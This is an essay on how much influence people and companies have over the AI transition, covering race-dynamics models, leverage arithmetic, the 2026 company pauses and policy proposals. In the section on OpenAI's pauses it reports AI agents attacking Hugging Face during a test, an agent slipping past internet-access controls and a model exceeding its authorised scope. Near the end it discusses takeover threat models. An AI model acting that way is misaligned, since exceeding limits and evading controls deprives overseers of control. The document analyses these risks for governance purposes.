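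Drago's example of renewable energy is better evidence that people can steer technology. Solar power was once too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for it, costs fell as production grew, and it now competes on price. Barnett and colleagues say people can restrict a technology when a good substitute exists, and solar power shows that people can sometimes create the substitute on purpose. For AI, the main question is whether tools that assist workers could become nearly as productive as systems that replace them. Drago thinks they might for a long time, especially if companies develop them while ordinary people still have wages to spend, but he admits he cannot guarantee it. He has a stake in the answer, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI for individual users. Barnett and colleagues may also have a stake, since their essay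 ends with a link for job applicants.

He also complains that their position is unfalsifiable, because if a technology appears, they can say it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, they can say the advantage was too small or not enough time has passed. They do argue this way about cloning, although they could be right. A fair test would require ranking technologies by expected advantage before anyone knew which ones societies had given up.

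### Who controls the technology, on what terms and when

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, mostly accepts that the list of inventions is fixed. A self-described technodeterminist, Keller thinks that how a society produces things largely predicts what the society is like. Rice farming, for example, needs shared irrigation and so has different social effects from wheat farming. But Keller points out that some societies stay different for a very long time, just as some water sits in lakes and glaciers instead of reaching the bottom of the valley. Thailand still has a king, and the Amish still live without much modern technology.

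Keller's main example is the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern such distant territories forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all bound to become independent. The United States broke away quickly, and Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully. In India, independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Someone who predicted only that all four countries would become independent would have been right, but would have missed most of what mattered to the people living there.

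Whether an outcome is overdetermined depends on how finely one describes it. The probability that somebody builds AI that can do most jobs may be near 1 whatever people do now, but the probability that somebody builds it and its owners share the proceeds may not be. Most of *G*, the difference in value between the possible outcomes, depends on details that the coarse description leaves out.

Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Barnett added that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AI might be bad for human welfare. Mechanize expects taxes and investments to spread the gains widely. Drago answers that governments living off oil have mostly neglected their people, except where citizens could credibly threaten them, and that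 automated repression could remove that threat. Both arguments are about politics, and a fixed order of inventions doesn't settle either.

Even if nuclear weapons were inevitable once physicists had split the atom, it still mattered that the United States had them first and that most countries never did. Nine states have them today, though many more could have built them.

Delaying a technology can also matter more than it seems. Five years of restrictions on encryption made little lasting difference, but a five-year delay could move the AI transition from 2027 to 2032. By Taylor and MacAskill's rough estimates, the future would be 30–50% more valuable after a transition in 2035 than after one in 2027. If that is even roughly right, people who can only delay AI could have a great deal of leverage.

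### Work that others would do anyway

Barnett and colleagues think people can choose only between speeding up automation themselves and leaving it to somebody else. This argument about replaceability may hold for an individual even if it fails for humanity as a whole, since a generation can have great leverage that no single member has.

A person's contribution is the difference between what happens with her and what happens without her. Suppose a company hires her to test its models for dangerous behaviour, and the next applicant would have done the job 90% as well. Her direct contribution is about a tenth of the job, and her total contribution also includes whatever the other applicant does instead. If the next applicant would have found only half the problems, her direct contribution is five times as large. Drago thinks replacement is unusually hard in AI, and cites Meta's reported offer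 of a billion dollars to one researcher, who turned it down.

An inventor often changes only when an invention arrives. If others would have built the same thing a year later, the inventor has brought its effects forward by a year. This makes Mechanize's position slightly awkward, because Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation to bring cures and wealth sooner, which means they believe they can affect when it happens. Anyone who joins them also bears some responsibility for the preparation time that everyone else loses. Keller makes a similar complaint, while accepting that people also die because of delay.

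The assumption that someone else will do the work also fails when everyone relies on it. If ten donors could each pay for a safety project and each assumes that another will, nobody pays. The assumption is safer for work that people have strong selfish reasons to do, such as building more capable AI, than for work that mainly benefits strangers or future people.

### Effort and log-odds

The S-shaped curve used earlier to compare early and late transitions also gives a way to measure how settled an outcome is. Let *p* be the probability of a good outcome. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds, wherever they start. If *B* is the starting level and *E* the extra effort, then

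ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *B* + α*E*, or *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*B* + α*E*)).

Differentiating *p* with respect to *E* gives the effect of a little more effort:

d*p*/d*E* = α × *p*(1 − *p*).

Leverage is *G* times this quantity. At *p* = 0.5, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, and at *p* = 0.99 or *p* = 0.01 it is about 0.01. With α = 0.1, one unit of effort raises a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points and a 99% chance by about 0.1 percentage points.

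In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2017, an investor hopes to raise a badly run drone company's chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. The security expert replies that the odds against success are about 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to 0%. If the company had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to about 47%.

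### Two meanings of a 50% forecast

Suppose you campaign for a city council bill and think it has an even chance of passing. Perhaps the members are undecided and will listen to the public. Or perhaps the mayor has already made up her mind and the members will follow her, but you don't know which side she is on. Your forecast is 50% in both cases, but lobbying the members will probably achieve much more if they are undecided.

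The example comes from Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Fin Moorhouse wrote around a model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato. They treat *p* as something a forecaster can be uncertain about. One can imagine running many copies of the present world, with tiny differences at the start, and counting the fraction that turn out well. If *p̄* is the forecaster's average estimate of that fraction, and effort works equally well in every case, the expected value of *p*(1 − *p*) is

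*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*. This follows because the average of *p*² is the variance plus *p̄*². Uncertainty about the true chance therefore always lowers expected leverage, and the more the possibilities cluster near 0 and 1, the more it does so.

Every row below describes someone whose forecast is exactly 50%. The figures are simple arithmetic from the formula.

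| What the forecaster believes about the true chance | Expected *p*(1 − *p*) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| It is 50% in every possible world | 0.25 | 100% |
| Almost nothing (the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, which favours values near 0 and 1) | 0.125 | 50% |
| The log-odds could equally well be anything between 10,000 to 1 against and 10,000 to 1 in favour | 0.054 | 22% |
| It is 50% in a tenth of possible worlds, and the rest split evenly between 1% and 99% | 0.034 | 14% |
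| It is 99% in half of possible worlds and 1% in the other half | 0.0099 | 4% |

Leverage is about 25 times higher in the top row than in the bottom row. An outcome can therefore have a 50% forecast even if we have almost no influence over it.

Reaching that conclusion takes a lot of confidence, as the rows in between show. In the fourth row, nine-tenths of the possible worlds are practically settled, but the undecided tenth supplies about three-quarters of the expected leverage. Someone with those beliefs should mostly plan for the undecided worlds, even though she probably doesn't live in one. Moorhouse was struck by how little allowing for uncertainty lowers expected leverage. The reduction is about 60% under his best-guess beliefs about whether humanity will flourish if it survives, which put most of the weight near zero. He estimates a smaller reduction for work on survival, partly because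 nuclear near-misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed. The adjustment roughly doubles how good such work looks relative to work on flourishing.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes there is a "true" probability for the forecaster to be uncertain about. A biased coin has one that can be estimated by flipping it many times, but nobody can rerun the century, and some people would say that the only probability is the forecaster's own. They can still ask how much their forecast would change under different actions, but they have to estimate this directly rather than infer it from *p*.

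A more serious problem is that α may vary. Forethought acknowledges that it differs enormously between problems, and even between successive units of effort on the same problem. A problem at *p* = 0.99 where effort works a hundred times better gives more leverage than one at *p* = 0.5. The model is best suited to comparing different forecasts of the same outcome, given the same kind of effort. Even then, the variance formula fails if effort works better in some worlds than in others. For example, a new safety technique might double the odds of success if AI is fairly easy to control and do nothing if it is very hard.

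The product *p*(1 − *p*) also applies only to small efforts. An effort large enough to multiply the odds by 99 raises a 1% chance to 50%, and a 50% chance to 99%. Both gains are 49 percentage points, so starting at 50% rather than 1% no longer gives a 25-fold advantage. A donor's effort is probably small, but a treaty between the largest governments might be a large one.

### What confident optimists and pessimists imply

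Named people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several, and Yudkowsky once gave a journalist an estimate of 99.5%.

| Forecaster | Probability of catastrophe | *p*(1 − *p*), at most |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | 0.005 |
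| Elon Musk | about 20% | 0.16 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 0.09–0.19 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | 0.09–0.16 |

In the model, effort would have to be about 1,600 times as effective for Yampolskiy as for Musk for the two to have the same leverage. But the forecasts aren't strictly comparable, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

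The last column gives upper limits, because it ignores uncertainty about the true chance. Hinton's figure might mean that the risk is about 15% in every possible world, or that the danger is almost certain in about 15% of worlds and almost absent in the others. The second reading would make his leverage about 13 times lower.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, gives no figure, but says doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that today's methods will not reach human-level AI for quite a while, and that AI is not "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions. If he is right and the risk is, say, 0.1%, one more person working against extinction achieves about 250 times less than she would if the risk were 50%. His claim about timing conflicts with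 most of the forecasts discussed earlier. Industrialisation also went well in some respects partly because people fought for changes, such as the end of slavery, so the comparison with earlier revolutions is a weaker reason for confidence than it sounds.

Optimism about an outcome can also depend on people working to bring it about. Someone might give a good outcome a 95% chance because she expects thousands of people to work hard on safety and governments to regulate dangerous models. One more worker would then add little, as one more voter does in a landslide. But the outcome isn't overdetermined, because it would be in doubt if her forecast persuaded those people to stop.

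### The pessimists' remaining lever

In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give AI systems goals that people would endorse) "or even try very hard". This is close to saying that things will go badly whatever people do now.

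He nevertheless proposed that people keep working and measure their progress in log-odds, so that doubling the odds of survival from one in a million to two in a million would count as much as doubling them from even to two to one. Early gains count this much because later ones build on them. Twenty doublings turn odds of a million to one against into roughly even odds. The first ten raise the probability from 0.0001% to only about 0.1%, and the next ten raise it to about 51%. Early gains therefore matter a lot if enough others follow, but very little otherwise.

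MIRI now puts its hopes in stopping AI development. In April 2026, in a summary of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it called catastrophe and human extinction the likely default outcome and compared four responses. It rejected an American race for superintelligence, light regulation, and a system in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It favoured an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to monitor and shut down dangerous AI projects around the world, followed by a long halt. Governments would track the advanced chips that AI developers need and restrict publication of some research. They could start building the off switch before agreeing that a halt is necessary.

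MIRI's position is therefore that a bad outcome is overdetermined only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Some invented numbers show how much this condition matters. Suppose survival has a probability of 1% if development continues and 90% if governments halt it, and a halt has a probability of 5%. The overall chance of survival is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.45%.

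Suppose an effort could add 0.1 to the log-odds of either a halt or survival without one. By this pessimist's estimates, working for a halt would raise the overall chance of survival by about 0.42 percentage points, and working on safety during continued development would raise it by about 0.09. The pessimist therefore has about four and a half times as much leverage through stopping AI as through making it safer. For someone who thinks survival is 90% likely with or without a halt, a halt would not change the chance of survival.

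Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls himself an optimist, although he believes that superintelligence would kill everyone. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports his argument that governments could stop the development of superintelligence more easily than they stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, because training large models depends on specialised chips from very fragile supply chains. He would still allow self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots.

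Barnett and colleagues also use nuclear weapons as their test case and draw the opposite conclusion. Stopping superintelligence may well be easier than stopping nuclear weapons, but the effort would also have to succeed more completely. The world has survived nine nuclear states, whereas on MIRI's view a single successful builder of superintelligence could kill everyone. However, MIRI wants a halt only until researchers understand how to build such systems safely. That is a long delay, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible.

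Even if rival companies and governments agreed to a halt, the means of enforcing it may not last. MIRI warns that controlling chips would become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act. If so, chip controls are an option mainly for people alive now, and they will become less effective as more countries learn to make the chips.

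## How competition between AI developers limits what anyone can change

A worldwide halt like the one MIRI wants would need rival companies and governments to stop together, and they are now racing. This kind of competition, called race dynamics, pushes developers or states to move faster or take more risk than they would alone. In a race, developers as a group may be able to change the outcome greatly while each of them can change it very little, like voters in a landslide election.

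Suppose three companies are building similar systems, and each would rather see all three go carefully than all three rush. If the other two rush, a company that goes carefully loses the market and hardly lowers the danger, because the others will build the dangerous system anyway. If the other two go carefully, a company that rushes wins the market and bears only part of the extra danger it creates. Each company therefore does better by rushing, whatever the others do, and all three get a result none of them wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe it as central to the case for racing between states, a case they reject.

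Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Gan estimates that a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. When they race, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If Gan assumes 25% instead, a common rule lowers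 the chance to about 4%.

### The race model

The best-known model of a race between AI developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

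A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ = 1, skipping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is large, skipping them helps relatively little.

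Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, so all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, it now runs a greater risk, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

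*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take the most risk, since they have little hope of winning otherwise. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters, and the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so cutting corners raises the risk without changing the winner.

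These are the chances of disaster from their formulas, for a few example values.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Adding more teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Reducing enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and making agreements that move everyone away from the equilibrium.

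"Racing to the Precipice" finds that information about rivals' progress can increase the danger, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Whether this counts against openness between companies depends on what they share. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every finding about capabilities stop racing, because none of them can get ahead. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Companies trying to keep an agreement may therefore need to know how close their rivals are, even though that knowledge may be dangerous when there is no agreement.

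People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's previous move, and their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. The experiment is weak evidence about companies with boards, regulators and billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that a leader should worry about how a rival will react to falling behind.

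### A leader who pauses alone

In the version where everyone knows everything, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Likewise, a lead measured in time limits how long the leader can pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading company will build a dangerously capable system in month 12 and its only rival will build one in month 15. The leader's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, which falls by one percentage point for each month the company pauses to work on safety. The rival is less careful, and its system would carry a 24% risk.

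| Who pauses | For how long | First dangerous system | Who builds it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | Month 12 | Leader | 20% |
| Leader | 2 months | Month 14 | Leader | 18% |
| Leader | 6 months | Month 15 | Rival | 24% |
| Rival | 6 months | Month 12 | Leader | 20% |
| Both | 6 months | Month 18 | Leader | 14% |

If the leader acts alone, its best option is to pause for just under three months, which lowers the risk to about 17%. If it pauses longer, the rival passes it, and a six-month pause is worse than none. The rival can't change anything by pausing alone.

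Even the three-month figure holds only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. If its lead is equally likely to be one month or five, a two-month pause is equally likely to give an 18% or a 24% risk. The average is 21%, so the leader would have done better not to pause. A rival that copies the leader's published methods, or steals its model, shortens the usable pause further.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes rough figures for the real race from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company can therefore pause for a few months at most before an American rival passes it. All the American companies together could pause for perhaps 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company passed them. A longer pause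 would require China to take part.

Who has leverage depends on how much time safety work needs. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could manage about a year at most without China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and so probably an international agreement. If he is right, the heads of the companies have much less leverage than Amodei suggests in his essays, and the people who could bring about an agreement with China have much more.

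Pausing one part of the work also delays dangerous systems by less than the length of the pause. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. Other research continued, and Lifland reports modelling that suggests a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next, do better in the same modelling. A 14-day wait, observed throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay a company's superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and its AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

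Whether one company's restraint achieves anything beyond delay depends on where the danger comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the first powerful AI is dangerous, so a careful company that loses the race has no effect on the risk. In Gan's model, every company's systems are dangerous while it develops them. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two respond as they like, those two cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to only 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Roughly four-fifths of that fall comes from the restrained company no longer adding danger of its own.

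An 18-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe would be a great deal of leverage for one company. On these assumptions, competition mainly makes the company unwilling to use it. Leverage counts even if it goes unused, so someone who expects every company's systems to be dangerous should conclude that the head of a leading company has high leverage and a strong incentive not to use it. Someone who expects the danger to come from whichever company builds such systems first should conclude that the same person can reduce the risk by at most the few points that a short lead allows.

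### Restraint and rivalry in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the policy the example above supports, since a company without a lead gains little by stopping alone. But if the leading companies are usually within a few months of each other, the conditions for a pause will seldom be met.

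In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. The letter committed no company to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, valued it for helping create common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

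OpenAI did stop some work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent slipped past the controls on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had already noted a lull among the leading companies in August, though they had no formal agreement to slow down.

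These pauses are the best evidence against the view that competition leaves a company no choice. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product while its rivals could carry on. But it acted after its own systems had misbehaved, and continuing could have lost it customers and led to lawsuits. In the race model, AI either works or causes a single disaster, so the model leaves out small accidents like these. Such accidents give companies a selfish reason to be careful, which weakens the prisoner's dilemma for dangers that give early warning, but not for those that first appear as a catastrophe.

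On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

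Only the evaluators are in place, and Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support. That support did not come, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

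On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The two governments can use these to discuss limits, but they don't slow any developer down. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI.

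Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speed as before. The accord could still lower the risk by increasing work on safety. If each company in the model spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though all of them would race faster. That reduction is larger than the effect of one company slowing down alone. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, so the reduction is what a stricter version might achieve.

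In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay and a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic. He asked Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The transfer may matter more than the delay, because it increases work on safety even if the delay doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities.

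Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would have started or when it will. In its October stock-market filing, the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 22 September and 9 November. These are fair reasons to discount the announcement. But the post also quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If that is accurate, Anthropic has already lost much of its lead through caution and still paused again.

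On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that eleven weeks after the first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

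The race model fits this year's record on speed fairly well. Each company slowed by weeks or a few months, no more than its lead allowed, and the companies' joint statements set no limit on anyone. The model fits less well on precautions, which companies increased without waiting for their rivals. Competition seems to have left them more room to change how carefully they develop AI than how fast.

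### Laboratories founded for the sake of safety

Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought others were building AI carelessly. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left OpenAI because they felt its leadership was not taking the issue seriously, and they wanted to do it their own way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he had earlier wondered whether to work on AI at all, and decided that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

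His strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed and rivals copy its practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. A few hours after Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, Altman did the same, which looks like an example. Zvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

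In both models, an extra competitor can increase the risk. In the race model with full enmity, μ = 1 and no information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two companies and 75% with three. Even a well-intentioned newcomer adds pressure if it competes for the lead. If it refuses to cut corners, it puts less pressure on the others but will rarely win. The models leave out the ways a newcomer might help, such as publishing safety research, changing what employees and customers expect, or gaining enough standing to propose limits that rivals take seriously. They also don't consider that someone else might have taken its place.

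As a hypothetical example, if founding such a company has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by five, the expected reduction is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point, a fifth of the size of the effect. At even odds it is zero. Founding Anthropic may have been among the most consequential decisions anyone has made about AI, while its founders had little leverage in the sense of expected good, because nobody could tell with much confidence whether they were raising or lowering the risk.

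Concern about AI's risks has not kept companies out of the race to build it. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. Each can reason that it would be worse for a less careful company to win, and if they all do, their concern adds competitors.

Policies meant to slow a rival have a similar problem. Amodei supports stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the American lead and allow more time for a pause. But the controls may also increase enmity, and in the race model the leader's safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*. If controls increase the lead by a quarter and enmity by half, the leader takes fewer precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it harder for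 the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy.

### The leverage of whoever can tip an agreement

Developers can reduce risk more together than alone, which also gives leverage to anyone who can help bring them together. In the pause example, the leader can get the risk down to about 17% by itself, and a joint six-month pause lowers it to 14%. If the leader has agreed and only the rival's signature is missing, that signature lowers the risk by three percentage points, although the rival could achieve nothing by pausing alone. In Gan's model, replacing the race with a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 points. An official who could raise the chance of such a rule by just one percentage point would lower the risk by about 0.7 points, far more than most people could hope to achieve in a career. Very few people are in that position, but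 a race probably gives those few more leverage than they would have if a single careful company were developing AI.

How easily companies or states can be brought to an agreement depends on what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still prefer to race if the others slowed down, so a promise will not hold without inspection and penalties. Gan's companies are in this position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states are not, because racing is riskier than its supporters believe, its benefits may be smaller, and it makes the other side more likely to race. If so, each state may race only because it expects the other to, and good evidence that the other will stop could be enough to make it stop too. Common knowledge, which Schulman valued in the employees' letter, would then be very useful, as would evaluators who can confirm that rivals are keeping their word.

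Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, so the plan would risk only part of the American lead. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland and Amodei disagree about both how dangerous AI is and how China would respond.

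Aguirre, a physicist who wants to prevent autonomous AI that is smarter than humans, argues that governments could still impose limits. They would require companies to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI, and set hard caps on both. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The most dangerous systems would need strong safety guarantees before anyone built them. As in MIRI's plan, governments could enforce the limits through the supply of specialised chips, partly with security features in the chips.

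A cap on computing power that applies to everyone limits the race directly, because a company can't win by using more than the law allows. Any one government could also begin with reporting and liability rules at home, without waiting for a treaty. Barnett and colleagues would expect such rules only to delay the technology, but no company in a race can impose a delay on everyone by itself. The plan would do less to slow developers who find better methods that need less computing power.

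Aguirre also thinks AI of this kind would take power instead of giving it to whoever built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, even if its rivals did. He says political will is missing, and he expects it to come, if it comes in time, from people realising what is happening. The attack on Hugging Face tested whether an alarming incident would be enough. Voluntary audits, talks with China and several appeals from the companies followed, but by early December Congress had not passed a law.

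## Whether influence peaks before, during or after the transition

The attack on Hugging Face led to audits and talks but no law. A worse incident in 2029 might lead to one, and people would then have more influence than people do now. But by then a law might come too late to help. Believing that people can influence the AI transition therefore doesn't settle when they can influence it most.

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* treats the transition as a set of decisions that vary in importance and in how easy they are to influence. Nobody can influence past decisions, and how easily a person can influence a future one depends on who she is and how many steps separate her from, say, the American president. Influence can therefore peak at different times for different people. An engineer who tests models may have the most while companies still use the methods she understands, and a diplomat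 may have the most when two governments are frightened enough to negotiate.

### Losing influence before anything visible happens

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the point of no return, the day when they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly. This could be years before any AI controls anything, so someone who expects transformative AI in 2032 and plans to be useful by 2031 might be too late.

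Kokotajlo gives three examples of how people could lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover before it happens. In the first, a company keeps a superhuman AI isolated, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to release their own. The takeover might take years, but nobody could prevent it. In the second, weaker systems are making so much money across the economy that attempts to slow them down fail, although safety research has fallen far behind. In the third, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that companies and governments no longer listen to warnings. The last two cases would not look like disasters at the time. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually, and that the loss may have begun years ago.

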